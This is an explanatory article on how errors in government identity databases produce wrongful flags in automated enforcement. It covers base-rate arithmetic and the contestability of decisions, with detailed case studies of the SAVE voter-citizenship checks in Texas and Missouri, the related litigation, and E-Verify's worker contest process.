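# Identity database errors and the contestability of automated enforcement decisions

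## From a record to an enforcement decision

An identity database is a government's store of records on who people are and what legal status they hold, such as citizen, permanent resident, refugee or visitor. Examples include civil registries, passport files, immigration case systems, social security rolls and fingerprint collections. Officials use these databases to issue passports and pay benefits. An immigration officer may also use one to decide whom to detain, an election office to decide whose name to strike from the voter roll, and a tax authority to decide whose payments to stop. These are adverse actions, meaning actions the state takes against a person because of a database result.

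Some errors in identity databases misstate the status of citizens and lawful residents. American immigration officers have detained American citizens for deportation. The British tax authority has cut off benefits to parents it wrongly believed had emigrated, and Kenya has refused identity cards to citizens listed in its files as refugees. Whether someone loses an afternoon or several years to such an error depends a good deal on whether they can learn of it, answer it and get it corrected in time. Lawyers and computer scientists call this ability contestability.

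### One invented case

Ines Duarte is an invented person, a nurse who moves from Portugal to the United States in 2009. The Social Security Administration, which pays public pensions and issues the number most American institutions use to identify people, gives her a number and correctly records her as a foreign national with permission to work. In 2018 she becomes a naturalized citizen, and the immigration agency notes this in its own files. The Social Security Administration has historically relied on people to come in and report a change of citizenship themselves, according to the fact-checking outlet PolitiFact. Ines doesn't know she should do this, so her Social Security record still lists her as a foreign national.

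Another department then copies the Social Security file, including the wrong entry, into a larger system that several agencies can search. Propagation is the copying of a wrong record into other systems whose users then act on it. It makes the error harder to remove, because the copies may stay wrong even if Ines corrects the original.

In 2026 her county's election office uploads its voter list to the larger system. The software compares names, dates of birth and parts of Social Security numbers to work out which record, if any, belongs to each voter. This step is called record matching, and it finds the correct record for Ines. A rule then compares two fields. Because the record lists her as a foreign national and the county lists her as a voter, the software puts a flag beside her name, which is a mark that singles a person out for checking or action. Hers is a wrongful flag, since she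 does not have the condition the check looks for.

Nothing has happened to Ines yet, and what happens next depends on the office. In some offices, a clerk might pull her registration form, see that she registered on the day of her citizenship ceremony, and drop the matter. Her county instead follows a fixed rule. It sends a letter asking for proof of citizenship within thirty days, then cancels the registration of everyone who has not replied.

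The letter that serves as Ines's notice should tell her that she has been flagged, on what evidence, and how to respond. Instead it mentions only "information received" and goes to an apartment she left two years ago. She learns of the cancellation in November, from a poll worker. By then the burden of proof is on her to show that she is not a foreigner. She finds her naturalization certificate, takes a morning off work and gets her registration back. But nobody corrects the Social Security entry or the copies of it, so the software will flag her again the next time the county uploads its list.

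### Four ways a flag goes wrong

Ines's trouble began with a stale record, one that was true when a clerk made it but has since become false. Three other kinds of error cause wrongful flags, and they can occur together.

A wrong match attaches one person's record to somebody else. Immigration officers checking whether the father of Davino Watson, a Jamaican-born American, was a citizen looked up Hopeton Livingston Watson instead of the father, Hopeton Ulando Watson, according to WGBH's *U.S. Citizen Who Was Held by ICE for 3 Years Denied Compensation* (2017). The risk grows when officials match whole lists that lack a common identifying number, because many people share a name and a birthday, as Protect Democracy's *DOGE and state voter rolls* notes of American citizenship checks.

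Officials sometimes treat a missing record as proof that an event did not happen. According to The Detail's *HMRC U-turn after families wrongly stripped of Child Benefit*, a mother who lived in Belfast flew from there to Italy and returned through Dublin. The British authorities had no record of her return, so they stopped her child benefit. According to the National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), HMRC, the tax authority, understood that travel data alone could not establish where someone lives, partly because the data record passengers' intentions to travel.

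The last error occurs when the system correctly matches a person to a record that mislabels them. For example, a Kenyan family registers as refugees during a drought to get food, and years later the daughter's fingerprints match a record that lists her as a refugee, although she is a citizen.

Each of the four errors takes different evidence to correct. One newer document is usually enough to correct a stale record. The victim of a wrong match has to show that she is not the other person, which is hard if the office has not told her who that person is. The mother in Belfast has to use school letters or doctor's appointments to prove that she was at home, because there is a gap in a border log. The Kenyan daughter has the hardest case, because the usual remedy, a more careful check of her identity, confirms the match. She has to challenge the label, and the evidence about how it got there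 may be decades old.

Wrong decisions can also have causes other than errors in the record. *Challenging the Machine* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024), a set of recommendations that followed a workshop of officials, technologists and advocates, identifies software that does not reflect the law it is meant to apply, and officials who misread an automated system's unclear recommendation. It also notes that a probabilistic tool makes a certain percentage of errors even when everyone uses it perfectly.

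### Why an accurate check can flag mostly the wrong people

Suppose that Ines's county has a million registered voters, of whom 1,000 are not citizens. The base rate, the share of the people checked who have the condition, is then one in a thousand. Suppose also that the check flags 90% of the noncitizens (its detection rate) and 1% of the citizens (its wrongful-flag rate). It then flags 900 noncitizens and 9,990 of the 999,000 citizens. About 92% of these 10,890 flags are wrong, although the check gives the right result for about 99% of the voters.

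The general formula is short:

share of flags that are wrong = b / (a + b)

Here a is the base rate times the detection rate, and b is (1 minus the base rate) times the wrongful-flag rate. For the county, a = 0.001 × 0.9 = 0.0009 and b = 0.999 × 0.01 = 0.00999, so the share is 0.00999 / 0.01089, or 0.92. The table varies the base rate and the wrongful-flag rate and keeps the detection rate at 90%.

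| Base rate | Wrongful-flag rate | Correct flags per million people | Wrongful flags per million people | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 900 | 9,990 | 92% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 900 | 999 | 53% |
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 9,000 | 9,900 | 52% |
| 1 in 10 | 1% | 90,000 | 9,000 | 9% |

Eleven of every twelve people the software flags on the voter roll are flagged wrongly, but only one in eleven would be if officials ran it on a group where the condition is common. Pollanen (2025), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, derives the same expression from Bayes' rule and concludes that when the base rate is far below the wrongful-flag rate, most flagged people are innocent, even if the wrongful-flag rate is small. Stricter criteria help, but they usually also miss more of the people officials are looking for.

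In 2012, Florida drew up a list of about 180,000 potential noncitizens on its voter rolls. PolitiFact reports that closer scrutiny cut it to about 2,600 names, then 198, then 85. Some people may have been dropped without proving citizenship, so these figures do not give an exact error rate, but the list was too unreliable to justify removing anyone from the rolls. Texas has since found citizens among the roughly 2,000 voters it flagged. The same problem arises at a larger scale in Europe's screening of airline passengers. Police units there compare booking data with databases and preset criteria to find terrorists and serious criminals, who are very rare among travellers. *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (Wernick, Söderholm and Medlar, 2025) cites an estimate that a system with 99.9% accuracy would still wrongly flag 500,000 passengers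 a year in the European Union.

An overall rate also hides which groups the errors affect. Suppose that 50,000 of the county's voters are naturalized citizens and that a fifth of them have a stale Social Security entry. Those 10,000 people account for nearly all the wrongful flags. The county can truthfully report a wrongful-flag rate of 1%, even though the rate is 20% for naturalized citizens and about zero for everyone else.

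A check that produces many wrongful flags can still be defensible. If each flag leads only to a clerk opening a second file, the 9,990 citizens lose nothing and may never know. The public seems willing to accept many wrongful flags on those terms, and perhaps on worse ones. Wernick and colleagues surveyed 1,550 Finnish adults and estimated that they would regard a false-positive rate of up to 14.7% as legitimate in air travel, which would mean wrongly flagging nearly 147,000 people in a county of a million. The researchers suggest that Finns' high trust in their authorities may explain the result, and they wonder whether people take proper account of harm to others. Wrongful flags become dangerous when an office treats a flag as a finding and cancels, detains or stops payment before anyone has looked further.

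### Lookups, rules and learned models

Most of the systems that produce these flags use no machine learning. SAVE, the US system for checking immigration status and citizenship, searches several government databases, and officials can upload voter lists to it in bulk (Campaign Legal Center, *What Is the SAVE System?*). The result depends on what the fields contain and how the software matches them.

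Even a simple rule can flag many innocent people. Pollanen imagines a system that tracks 1,000 attributes of each person, such as places visited, where an innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching a suspicious pattern on any one of them. The chance of an innocent person matching 15 attributes chosen in advance is about one in 30 decillion. But if the system flags anyone who matches at least 15 of the 1,000, it would flag about 226 innocent people in a city of a million. Telling those people that the chance of a false match was one in 30 decillion would badly mislead them about the evidence against them.

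A machine-learning model replaces the handwritten rule with a pattern estimated from past cases, and usually produces a score. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) describe a system that flags a person if p̂(x̃) > τ, where x̃ is the stored data about the person, p̂ is the model's estimate of the probability that the person has the condition, and τ is a threshold that the decision maker picks. Any error in the record carries over into x̃, as it did for Ines. The model's estimate p̂ can also be wrong. By choosing τ, the office sets how many wrongful flags it will accept.

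The base rate matters just as much. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) examines predictions of violent reoffending by COMPAS, a risk score used in American criminal courts. In the paper's data, 17.3% of defendants reoffended violently, and 47% of the flags were correct. At the base rates of 2% to 5% that the paper considers typical for violent felony arrests before trial, the projected share of correct flags falls to between 8% and 18%.

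A flagged person has to argue differently against a model's score than against a lookup. Ines can point to one wrong field, but someone with a score of 0.83 has to contest a result based on dozens of fields and a threshold. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the standard techniques for explaining such models show only that the model errs somewhere near that person's case, which is not enough to overturn the decision. They name three kinds of evidence that should be enough: a wrong stored fact that would change the result if corrected, a relevant fact the model never received, and a conflicting prediction from another model with equally good support. The first two would work equally well against a decision based on a lookup.

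### What contestability means

Landau and colleagues define contestability as "the ability to effectively challenge a decision". The definition needs a time limit for enforcement, because a correction helps much less after the deportation or the election. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency asks for a "timely process" in *8. Contestability*. Contestability is therefore an affected person's practical ability to learn of a decision, challenge it and have it corrected before serious harm. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, use the word more narrowly, for the information that gives a person a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked. They require evidence of a serious possibility of error, enough to trigger a review. That standard is sensible for a flagged person too, but information alone would not have helped Ines if the county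 had refused to look at her certificate.

An explanation is therefore only part of what a person needs to contest a decision. "Our records show that you are not a citizen" fully explains why Ines was flagged, but it doesn't help her unless someone will accept proof that she is one. An explanation can also fail to reveal the error. Huang and Grote describe a woman whom a bank refuses a mortgage because its figure for her debts is out of date. The bank could give her many true explanations of what would have changed the outcome, but only some would reveal the mistake. It would do better to show her the record and ask whether it is right.

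Human review, a check by an official who can reject the system's output, is the safeguard that governments mention most often. It does not by itself make a decision contestable, although many people equate the two. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021), an analysis of public submissions to an Australian discussion paper on AI, found no agreement on what contestability is, but a heavy emphasis on human review. A reviewer who checks Ines's flag against the same Social Security entry will confirm it without Ines having any part in the process. Reviewers are also prone to automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. The strength of this bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and whether the reviewer is accountable for the result. *Discrimination, artificial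 intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) warns that officials may also "rubber stamp" a prepared decision because they lack the time, context or skills to do anything else.

In its 2022 judgment on passenger screening, the European Union's top court relied heavily on human verification of automated hits. The legal scholars Christian Thönnes and Niovi Vavoula, in *Automated predictive threat detection after Ligue des Droits Humains* (Verfassungsblog, 2023), doubt that officials can meaningfully review thousands of false matches, and note that the court never addressed the base-rate problem that produces them.

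Compensation comes after the harm, if it comes at all. Davino Watson spent more than three years in immigration detention. At the start, he told the officers that he was a citizen and gave them a telephone number for his father and stepmother, but they did not call it. A trial court found the government liable for false imprisonment, but in July 2017, nine years after his arrest, an appeals court left him without compensation (LexisNexis, *CA2 on Equitable Tolling*, 2017).

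## Citizenship checks on American voters: the SAVE system

Ines Duarte is fictional, but the system that flagged her works much like SAVE (Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements), which the US Department of Homeland Security runs. Since May 2025, American election offices have been able to upload their whole voter lists to SAVE and learn which voters it could not confirm as citizens. SAVE looks up records and does not use a learned model.

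### From benefit claims to voter rolls

Congress created SAVE in 1986 so that agencies paying public benefits could check the immigration status of noncitizens who applied for them. *League of Women Voters v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2026), a ruling by the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., on the lawsuit over SAVE, describes how the system worked for nearly four decades. A benefits clerk entered one applicant's immigration number, SAVE searched the department's immigration files and returned a status, and the clerk's agency decided the claim. People born in the United States usually have no immigration file, so SAVE could not confirm that they were citizens.

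Election offices could use the old SAVE but rarely did, because each query cost money, covered one person, and required an immigration number that they almost never have (Friedman and Orey, 2026, *Evaluating How the USCIS SAVE System Performs in Practice*).

In March 2025 President Trump ordered the department to give state and local officials a way to verify voters' citizenship, and ordered the Social Security Administration to open its records for this. The new version of SAVE went live two months later. In the Supreme Court's *Department of Homeland Security v. League of Women Voters* (2026), the justices identify two key changes: SAVE now checks Social Security records, and officials can search for many people at once. The department also dropped the fee. Because most Americans have a Social Security record, a system for checking foreign nationals could now check most of the population.

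In June 2025, David Jennings, a deputy in the verification division of US Citizenship and Immigration Services (the branch of the department that operates SAVE), told a group of activists that his team "tested it and deployed it to our users in two weeks". ProPublica obtained a recording of his remarks and reported on it with The Texas Tribune. Jennings's superior, Brian Broderick, denied that the launch was reckless or untested. By October 2025, state voting agencies had submitted more than 46 million queries.

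### One query, from upload to reply

The appeals court's ruling and the reporters' account of the agency's emails together give the sequence.

1. An election official logs in to the SAVE website and uploads a file containing each voter's name, date of birth and full or partial Social Security number.
2. The department sends the file on to the Social Security Administration.
3. The Social Security Administration compares the name, date of birth and number with its own records and marks each as a match or a mismatch.
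4. It returns those results with yes-or-no entries for whether the person is a citizen, foreign-born or dead, and adds the place of birth and an immigration number where it has them. If the state sent only part of a Social Security number, it also gives the department the full one.
5. If the Social Security entry does not show a citizen, the department searches its other sources. These did not include passport records when the first states ran their lists.
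6. The official reads the results on the website or downloads them in bulk. SAVE may confirm that the voter is a citizen, ask the office to resubmit with more information, or instruct it to contact the voter.

SAVE can reply in seconds, or in days if a person has to step in. The Supreme Court's majority writes that an agency must contact anyone whose citizenship SAVE cannot confirm and ask for proof. Neither court describes a federal official contacting the voter or showing her the Social Security entry that caused the problem. What happens to the voter therefore depends on how the state treats an unconfirmed result, and Texas and Missouri handled these results very differently.

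### Why a citizen can look like a foreigner

Ines's stale Social Security entry is a common kind of error. Several audits have found the Social Security Administration's citizenship data outdated or incomplete. The agency has acknowledged the problem in a letter that lawyers obtained during an earlier case. According to Fair Elections Center's *Voting Rights Project*, the agency confirmed in that letter that the data are not reliable for checking citizenship.

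The Department of Homeland Security has better citizenship information because its own officers naturalize people. When Missouri officials asked why SAVE had identified a voter as a noncitizen in one search and a citizen in a later one, a staff member at Citizenship and Immigration Services explained that some of the most accurate citizenship data was in department files that SAVE still could not search. Searching those files requires the voter's immigration number, which staff cannot always find. Since the 2025 overhaul, election offices no longer have to supply that number, but the department still needs it to open the right file. The Social Security Administration's reply includes the number only if the agency has one on record.

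Passport records fill part of the gap, because the State Department asks for proof of citizenship before issuing a passport. But they don't cover naturalized citizens who have never applied for one. The Brennan Center, a legal research institute, also quotes a 2018 finding by the US Commission on Civil Rights that SAVE lacked records for some naturalized citizens and some people who acquired citizenship through their parents.

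### Texas

By September 2025 Texas had uploaded its entire roll of more than 18 million registered voters to SAVE. In late October, during early voting for state and local elections, Secretary of State Jane Nelson announced that SAVE had identified 2,724 potential noncitizens. Her office sent each county its share of the names without checking them against any other record. A spokesperson later explained that the office is not an investigative agency.

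The state could have checked the list against its own driver's licence records. The Texas Department of Public Safety had taken the voter registrations of hundreds of people on the list. It makes licence applicants prove that they are citizens or lawfully present, and it keeps copies of their documents. Several county officials told reporters that they had not thought to ask the department. Those who did ask often found proof quickly. Potter County cleared three of its nine flagged voters this way, and neighbouring Randall County confirmed that one in five had a US passport.

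Counties treated flagged voters differently. Some clerks waited for clearer instructions from the state. Others mailed letters asking for documents, and voters who did not answer within 30 days could lose their registration. A clerk in Anderson County said she gave people many chances, partly because she did not want to look "stupid" by removing citizens. Frank Phillips, the elections administrator in Denton County, near Dallas, removed everyone who missed the deadline because he understood the state's instructions to require it, but he worried that some of them were eligible.

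Under Texas law, a voter whose registration has been cancelled can get it back immediately by showing proof of citizenship at an elections office or a polling place. This works well for voters who know about the cancellation in advance, but someone who first hears of it at the polling place, as Ines did, probably has her naturalization certificate at home.

Voting rights groups and several voters sued in March 2026, arguing that the state should have consulted its licence records first. On May 4, more than six months after announcing the flags, the secretary of state's office asked the Department of Public Safety to check the flagged voters against those records, which it finished doing on June 16. By August, Texas counties had spent about nine months asking some citizens for documents that the department already had. That month the state's elections director, Christina Adkins, told counties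 to reinstate voters whose proof the department held, without asking them for anything more, The Texas Tribune reported.

By mid-September, Texas had confirmed that 578 of the 2,724 flagged voters were citizens. Passport data that the federal government added after Texas ran its search accounted for 506 of them. Repeating the search with that data would therefore have corrected most of the errors that Texas knows about. The state also referred 117 people to the attorney general for investigation of possible noncitizen voting, and state and federal prosecutors announced charges against seven people (Contreras, 2026, *Texas and feds announce noncitizen voting charges against seven people*).

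### One in five, or one in 31,000

Of the 2,724 voters flagged, 578 were citizens, so 21% of the flags were wrong. Those 578 were 0.003% of the 18 million voters checked, or about one in 31,000. Opponents of SAVE tend to cite the first percentage and supporters the second, and both are correct. SAVE wrongly flagged Texans at a rate about 300 times lower than the 1% assumed for Ines's county, but noncitizens are so rare on the rolls that a fifth of the flags were still wrong.

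The 21% figure should guide a clerk deciding how much a flag proves about the person it names. The one-in-31,000 figure helps a legislator estimate how many citizens a statewide search will trouble, although the risk to a naturalized citizen is much higher.

Both numbers are also minimums, because many people never answered. In Denton County, for example, SAVE flagged 84 voters. Twelve proved that they were citizens. Another 14 had marked on their registration forms that they were not citizens, and election workers had registered them anyway. Nobody could establish the status of the other 58, so the share of the county's flags that were wrong could be anywhere from 14%, if all 58 are noncitizens, to 83%, if all are citizens. Phillips told reporters that his "gut feeling" was that more of the flagged voters were citizens than not.

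Statewide, about 2,000 people are among neither the 578 confirmed citizens nor the 117 referrals. Some are noncitizens whom a county registered by mistake. Others did not reply to the letter, which is weak evidence that they are noncitizens. A noncitizen may ignore it because she cannot prove citizenship, but a citizen may have moved or may mistake a demand for her naturalization papers for a scam.

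Adkins told the counties that most of the SAVE data agreed with the licence records, but this supports the remaining flags less than it seems to, because licence records go out of date in the same way. In an April 2026 letter to Citizenship and Immigration Services, details of which The Texas Tribune published, Nelson herself wrote that she knew of cases where state licence records gave the wrong citizenship status for a voter. Someone who got a licence as a permanent resident and naturalized later could easily be listed as a noncitizen in both files, which would then agree but both be wrong.

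The known error rate has also risen as officials have looked harder. Early in 2026, ProPublica and The Texas Tribune collected data from 97 counties that had tried to verify their flags and found that just over 5% of the flags had proved wrong. By September, the statewide figure was 21%. In December 2025, Travis County, which includes Austin, learned that 11 of its 97 flagged voters had proved their citizenship to the licensing department. The county later put the number at 65, according to The Washington Times (2026).

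### Missouri

Missouri checked far fewer people than Texas, about 6,000 voters whom state officials had some reason to suspect, and had results by October 2025. In early November a federal official wrote to Missouri and four other states that some of the people SAVE had identified as noncitizens were citizens, and attached corrected results. The secretary of state's office then sent the updated lists to the counties. It promised to verify the findings and told local officials to block the flagged voters from voting in the meantime.

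County clerks objected almost immediately. Brianna Lennon, the clerk of Boone County, opened the file of the second person on her list and found the initials of one of her staff, who had helped the man register at his naturalization ceremony. On a group call, clerks said they recognized neighbours and colleagues on their lists. The election board in the city of St. Louis followed its attorney's advice and did not change the status of its flagged voters. About 70 clerks from both parties wrote to the speaker of the state House that there were better ways than SAVE to keep noncitizens off the rolls.

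In January 2026, after the federal government added passport data to SAVE, the state sent counties shorter lists and told them to restore the voters SAVE had flagged in error. St. Louis County's list fell from 691 names to 133, and Boone County's from 74 to 33. The state planned to write to the people still on the lists and give them 90 days to respond, compared with 30 in Texas.

| Place | Voters flagged | Since cleared as citizens | Share of flags known to be wrong |
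|---|---|---|---|
| Texas, whole state | 2,724 | 578 | 21% |
| Travis County, Texas | 97 | 65 | 67% |
| Denton County, Texas | 84 | 12 | 14% |
| Moore County, Texas | 11 | 6 | 55% |
| St. Louis County, Missouri | 691 | 558 | 81% |
| Boone County, Missouri | 74 | 41 | 55% |

The shares vary so much partly because some offices checked more thoroughly than others. Missouri's choice of voters probably matters too. A list of people officials already suspect of being foreign is likely to contain many naturalized citizens, the group whose Social Security entries are most often out of date. So a targeted search can produce a larger share of wrongful flags than a search of everyone, even though it raises the base rate of noncitizens.

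The order of events in Missouri harmed voters' ability to contest decisions more than the error rate did. Texas voters had 30 days to respond before their county acted, but Missouri told clerks to suspend people's right to vote before hearing from them, based on results that nobody in the state had checked. When reporters asked Secretary of State Denny Hoskins whether that was a problem, he said it was a "good point".

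### The national totals

The federal government said in its appeal to the Supreme Court that SAVE had verified more than 65 million voters in 26 states and flagged 28,635 as potential noncitizens, according to NPR's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026). That is about one voter in 2,300, including those flagged wrongly.

The numbers shrink when states investigate. Friedman and Orey report that Utah checked more than two million records in April 2026 and found 27 noncitizens and another 25 likely ones. Georgia's latest review, which combined SAVE results with a state audit, found about 430 potential noncitizens who had voted in the past three decades, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *The hunt for noncitizen Georgia voters yields few results* (2026). In 2024 Georgia had found 20 noncitizens among more than eight million registrations,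 and nine of the 20 had voted. By October 2026, officials in Texas and Maricopa County, Arizona, which together have more than 20 million registered voters, had confirmed or referred for investigation 125 cases of noncitizen voting, according to Declare's *Texas, Arizona Officials Release New Findings about Noncitizen Voters* (2026). Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin has publicized a figure of 250,000, but PolitiFact points out that the department's data do not show whether the people counted ever voted.

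The Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank where Friedman and Orey work, published the most careful outside study of the errors on December 7, 2026. The center collected evidence from election offices and obtained detailed data from four jurisdictions. Across those four, 22% of the people SAVE had flagged were citizens, according to News From The States' *After DHS flagged possible noncitizen voters* (2026). The four jurisdictions are not a national sample, but the result is very close to the Texas figure.

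Nissenbaum (2026), in *Disputed federal tool used to check voter citizenship is unreliable*, writes that SAVE misidentified at least one in five American voters as noncitizens, but the study's one in five refers only to flagged voters. Taken literally, Nissenbaum's statement would mean more than 13 million errors among the 65 million people checked, yet the same article reports that hundreds of Americans were mistakenly flagged.

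Citizenship and Immigration Services has put SAVE's accuracy at between 97% and 99%. Rosemary Jenks of the Immigration Accountability Project, an advocacy group, told The Washington Times that she was "pretty happy with that for a government program". The figure makes sense only as a rate over all the answers SAVE gives, nearly all of which confirm a citizen's status, because at most 79% of its flags in Texas are right. A program that looked nothing up and declared every Texas voter a citizen would score higher on this measure while finding no noncitizens. It would be right about more than 99.98% of the roll even if all 2,724 flagged voters were noncitizens and SAVE had missed no others.

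### The case for SAVE

Broderick's defence is that his agency only supplies information. If SAVE can verify a voter's citizenship, the matter ends there, and if it cannot, he told reporters, "it's up to you to determine" whether the person belongs on the roll. The Bipartisan Policy Center partly agrees. It found that SAVE performs poorly when used alone to determine citizenship, but considers it valuable as a first screen. Richer (2026), a former election official, writes in *Supreme Court Reauthorizes SAVE Program, but It’s Not as Big a Deal* that SAVE's return might even be a small win for the voter rolls.

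Some of the flags were correct. Besides the 14 people in Denton County, clerks elsewhere in Texas found voters who had stated on their forms that they were not citizens, and others who said they had misunderstood the question when they applied for a licence. An agency's mistake can add more noncitizens to the rolls. In New Jersey, an error involving the state's Motor Vehicle Commission led to the registration of 6,600 noncitizens, fewer than 400 of whom voted, News From The States reported. Finding such people early also helps them, since a noncitizen who votes commits a crime even if a clerk put her on the roll.

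SAVE also compares well with what states had before. In 2019 Texas tried to find noncitizens using its own data but abandoned the attempt after misidentifying thousands of citizens. In the April letter, Nelson raised complaints but also called SAVE a critically important data set. Lennon said she would happily accept data that helped her correctly identify noncitizens.

These are good reasons to run the search, but they don't justify acting on a flag that nobody has checked. In practice, each office left the checking to somebody else. Broderick left it to the states, and the Texas secretary of state's office left it to the counties. Some counties, unsure how to investigate, left it to the voters by mailing them letters that demanded proof of citizenship, although no official had added any evidence to the original flag.

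### From a flag to a criminal investigation

The federal government's conduct also weakens Broderick's defence. He told a conference that when SAVE flags voters as noncitizens, his agency also refers them to the department for possible criminal investigation, since falsely claiming citizenship when registering is a crime. By mid-January 2026 the department had referred about 10,000 people out of 49.5 million registrations checked, according to an agency spokesman. A flag can therefore start a criminal inquiry while a county clerk is still checking whether it is correct.

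Few of these inquiries seem to lead to prosecution. In Minnesota, Fifield (2026) reports for ProPublica, federal agents looking for noncitizen voters subpoenaed records on about 130 people and had referred one for prosecution by late March 2026. The state's second-ranking federal prosecutor, a former Republican candidate for Congress, called the process "dysfunctional" in an email to Washington. It is unclear how many of the leads came from SAVE. Still, if any of the 130 were citizens, agents would have collected their voting histories because of data from SAVE or another source, and they might never have found out.

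A whistleblower's allegations from September 2026, relayed in a letter from Senator Padilla's office (2026) to California's attorney general, suggest how a mistaken lead could spread further. The whistleblower says managers at Citizenship and Immigration Services told fraud officers to investigate 40 suspected unlawful voters a day each, about 12 minutes per person, and pressed them to enter people in TECS, a federal system of law enforcement and border inspection records. According to the letter, the agency's training materials state that citizens would be among those investigated. Nobody has tested these claims in court. If they are accurate, such errors would be especially harmful, because a county clerk who restores a voter's registration cannot correct a federal law enforcement record.

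### The lawsuit

The nonpartisan League of Women Voters sued in September 2025 with a privacy group, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, and several citizens. Their claims concerned data sharing more than accuracy. They argued that the Social Security Act makes the records confidential, that the Privacy Act (which also contains the federal rules on computer matching) required the government to consult the public first, and that the overhaul was arbitrary. Judge Sparkle Sooknanan declined to block SAVE in November 2025 because the plaintiffs had not shown irreparable harm. On June 22, 2026, she ruled for them on all their claims and vacated (cancelled) the overhaul. She faulted the government for pooling citizenship data that it knew to be unreliable, according to Campaign Legal Center's *LWV v. DHS Summary Judgment Opinion* (2026). The following month, a different federal judge ordered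 the department to restore access for Florida, Ohio, Iowa and Indiana under an earlier settlement.

The government asked the D.C. Circuit to suspend Sooknanan's ruling during its appeal, and on September 4 the judges refused by two votes to one. They did so mainly on procedural grounds, because the government had raised its central arguments about the Social Security Act only after losing. Sooknanan had invited it to file a motion asking her to consider them, but it went straight to the appeals court instead. The majority also found that the late arguments did not make a strong enough case. Judge Gregory Katsas dissented.

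Three weeks later, on September 25, the Supreme Court granted the suspension. The Department of Homeland Security's *DHS v League of Women Voters Stay Application* (2026) argued that the plaintiffs lacked standing, the legal injury needed to sue. The justices disagreed because of one member of the plaintiff organizations, called J. Doe 4 in court papers. She is a naturalized citizen registered to vote in Louisiana, and her Social Security record does not accurately show her citizenship. If SAVE had kept running, she would probably have had to supply extra proof, which the Court considered a sufficient injury.

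On the substance, the majority sided with the government. It relied on section 1373, part of a 1996 immigration law. Under that section, despite any other law, nobody may prohibit or restrict a government body or official from sending citizenship information to the department or receiving it from the department. The majority reasoned that Congress had therefore authorized the department to request and receive this information. Otherwise, an official at the Social Security Administration would have to break either section 1373 or the privacy statutes. Another part of the section requires the department to answer states and local agencies that want to verify someone's citizenship, and the majority thought Congress had envisaged something like the new SAVE there.

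Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson dissented, joined by Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Elena Kagan. She read section 1373 as a limit on people and agencies. She argued that when a statute itself forbids a disclosure, the restriction comes from the statute, so no official or agency has violated section 1373. The majority called this distinction illusory because somebody has to invoke the statute to refuse a request.

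The argument over section 1373 is only about who may see the records. J. Doe 4's inaccurate record allowed the plaintiffs to sue, but the majority did not consider it when weighing who would suffer while the case went on. It focused on the government, which could not use its preferred program to answer states and local officials. Federal law bans systematic removals from the rolls in the 90 days before a federal election but allows inquiries into individual voters, and the majority noted that Sooknanan's order prevented the department from helping with those too. Jackson objected that her colleagues had ignored the risk that states would cancel the registrations of recently naturalized citizens or make them prove their citizenship before voting.

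The suspension lasts until the D.C. Circuit decides the appeal and the Supreme Court resolves any further petition. The appeals court has expedited the case, and the Supreme Court's docket had no new entry by late November. The order came too late to change much before the November 2026 midterms. In late September, the election experts quoted in News From The States' *Trump thwarted in hunt for rare noncitizen voters as midterms near* (2026) expected a limited immediate effect, and the search for noncitizens had not led to large purges.

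The source data may be improving. Newsroom America reported that on October 20, 2026, the Social Security Administration announced it had updated about 25 million records with missing citizenship information. The update should help people whose entries were blank. But Ines's entry listed her as a foreign national, and correcting it would require the agency to notice that she had since become a citizen.

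## Work authorization checks in the United States: E-Verify

Employers were checking people against Social Security records long before election offices did so through SAVE. E-Verify tells an employer whether government records show that a new employee may work in the United States. US Citizenship and Immigration Services runs it with the Social Security Administration. Congress ordered it in a 1996 immigration law. It began in November 1997 as Basic Pilot, in the five states with the largest unauthorized immigrant populations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Electronic Employment Eligibility Verification* (2016). Most employers can choose whether to use it, and nearly 1.4 million were using it by mid-2025, the Migration Policy Institute reports.

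Like SAVE, E-Verify looks up records and applies matching rules. The government has repeatedly paid the research firm Westat to evaluate it, so there is an unusually long record of its errors and of what happens to the workers it wrongly flags.

### From a query to a result

Every new employee in the United States fills in Form I-9, stating whether she is a citizen, and shows documents that prove her identity and right to work. An employer that uses E-Verify must enter these details by the third business day after she starts paid work, according to NFIB, a small-business association. Westat's *Findings of the E-Verify Program Evaluation* (2009) describes what the system does next.

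1. It compares her name, date of birth and Social Security number with the Numident, the Social Security Administration's master file of everyone who has ever received a number.
2. If she says she is a citizen and the file agrees, the employer receives a confirmation within seconds.
3. If the file matches her identity but does not show that she is a citizen, the system searches naturalization records. Since 2009 it has also searched passport records if she showed the employer a passport.
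4. If she says she is not a citizen, the system also searches immigration records. It may show the employer a stored photograph to compare with the one on her document.
5. If something does not match, the system asks the employer to look for typing errors. In immigration cases a federal employee then searches further databases, usually within a day.
6. If the mismatch remains, the employer receives a tentative nonconfirmation, which is E-Verify's flag.

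### The worker's contest

E-Verify sends the flag to the employer, who must tell the worker about it in writing and explain that she may contest it. If she chooses not to, the system issues a final nonconfirmation, and the government expects the employer to dismiss her promptly.

If a worker contests a mismatch, the employer records this in E-Verify and gives her a referral letter. For a mismatch with the Numident, she has eight federal workdays to visit a Social Security office with documents that correct the record, according to the Social Security Administration's Office of the Inspector General. For a mismatch with immigration records, she contacts Citizenship and Immigration Services, which is much less likely to ask for a visit. The government has ten federal workdays from the referral to settle the case, or longer if she is waiting for a document such as a birth certificate. Until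 then, the employer may not dismiss her, keep her from working, delay her training or cut her pay because of the mismatch. If she proves her case, the result changes to a confirmation. If she misses the deadline, the mismatch becomes final.

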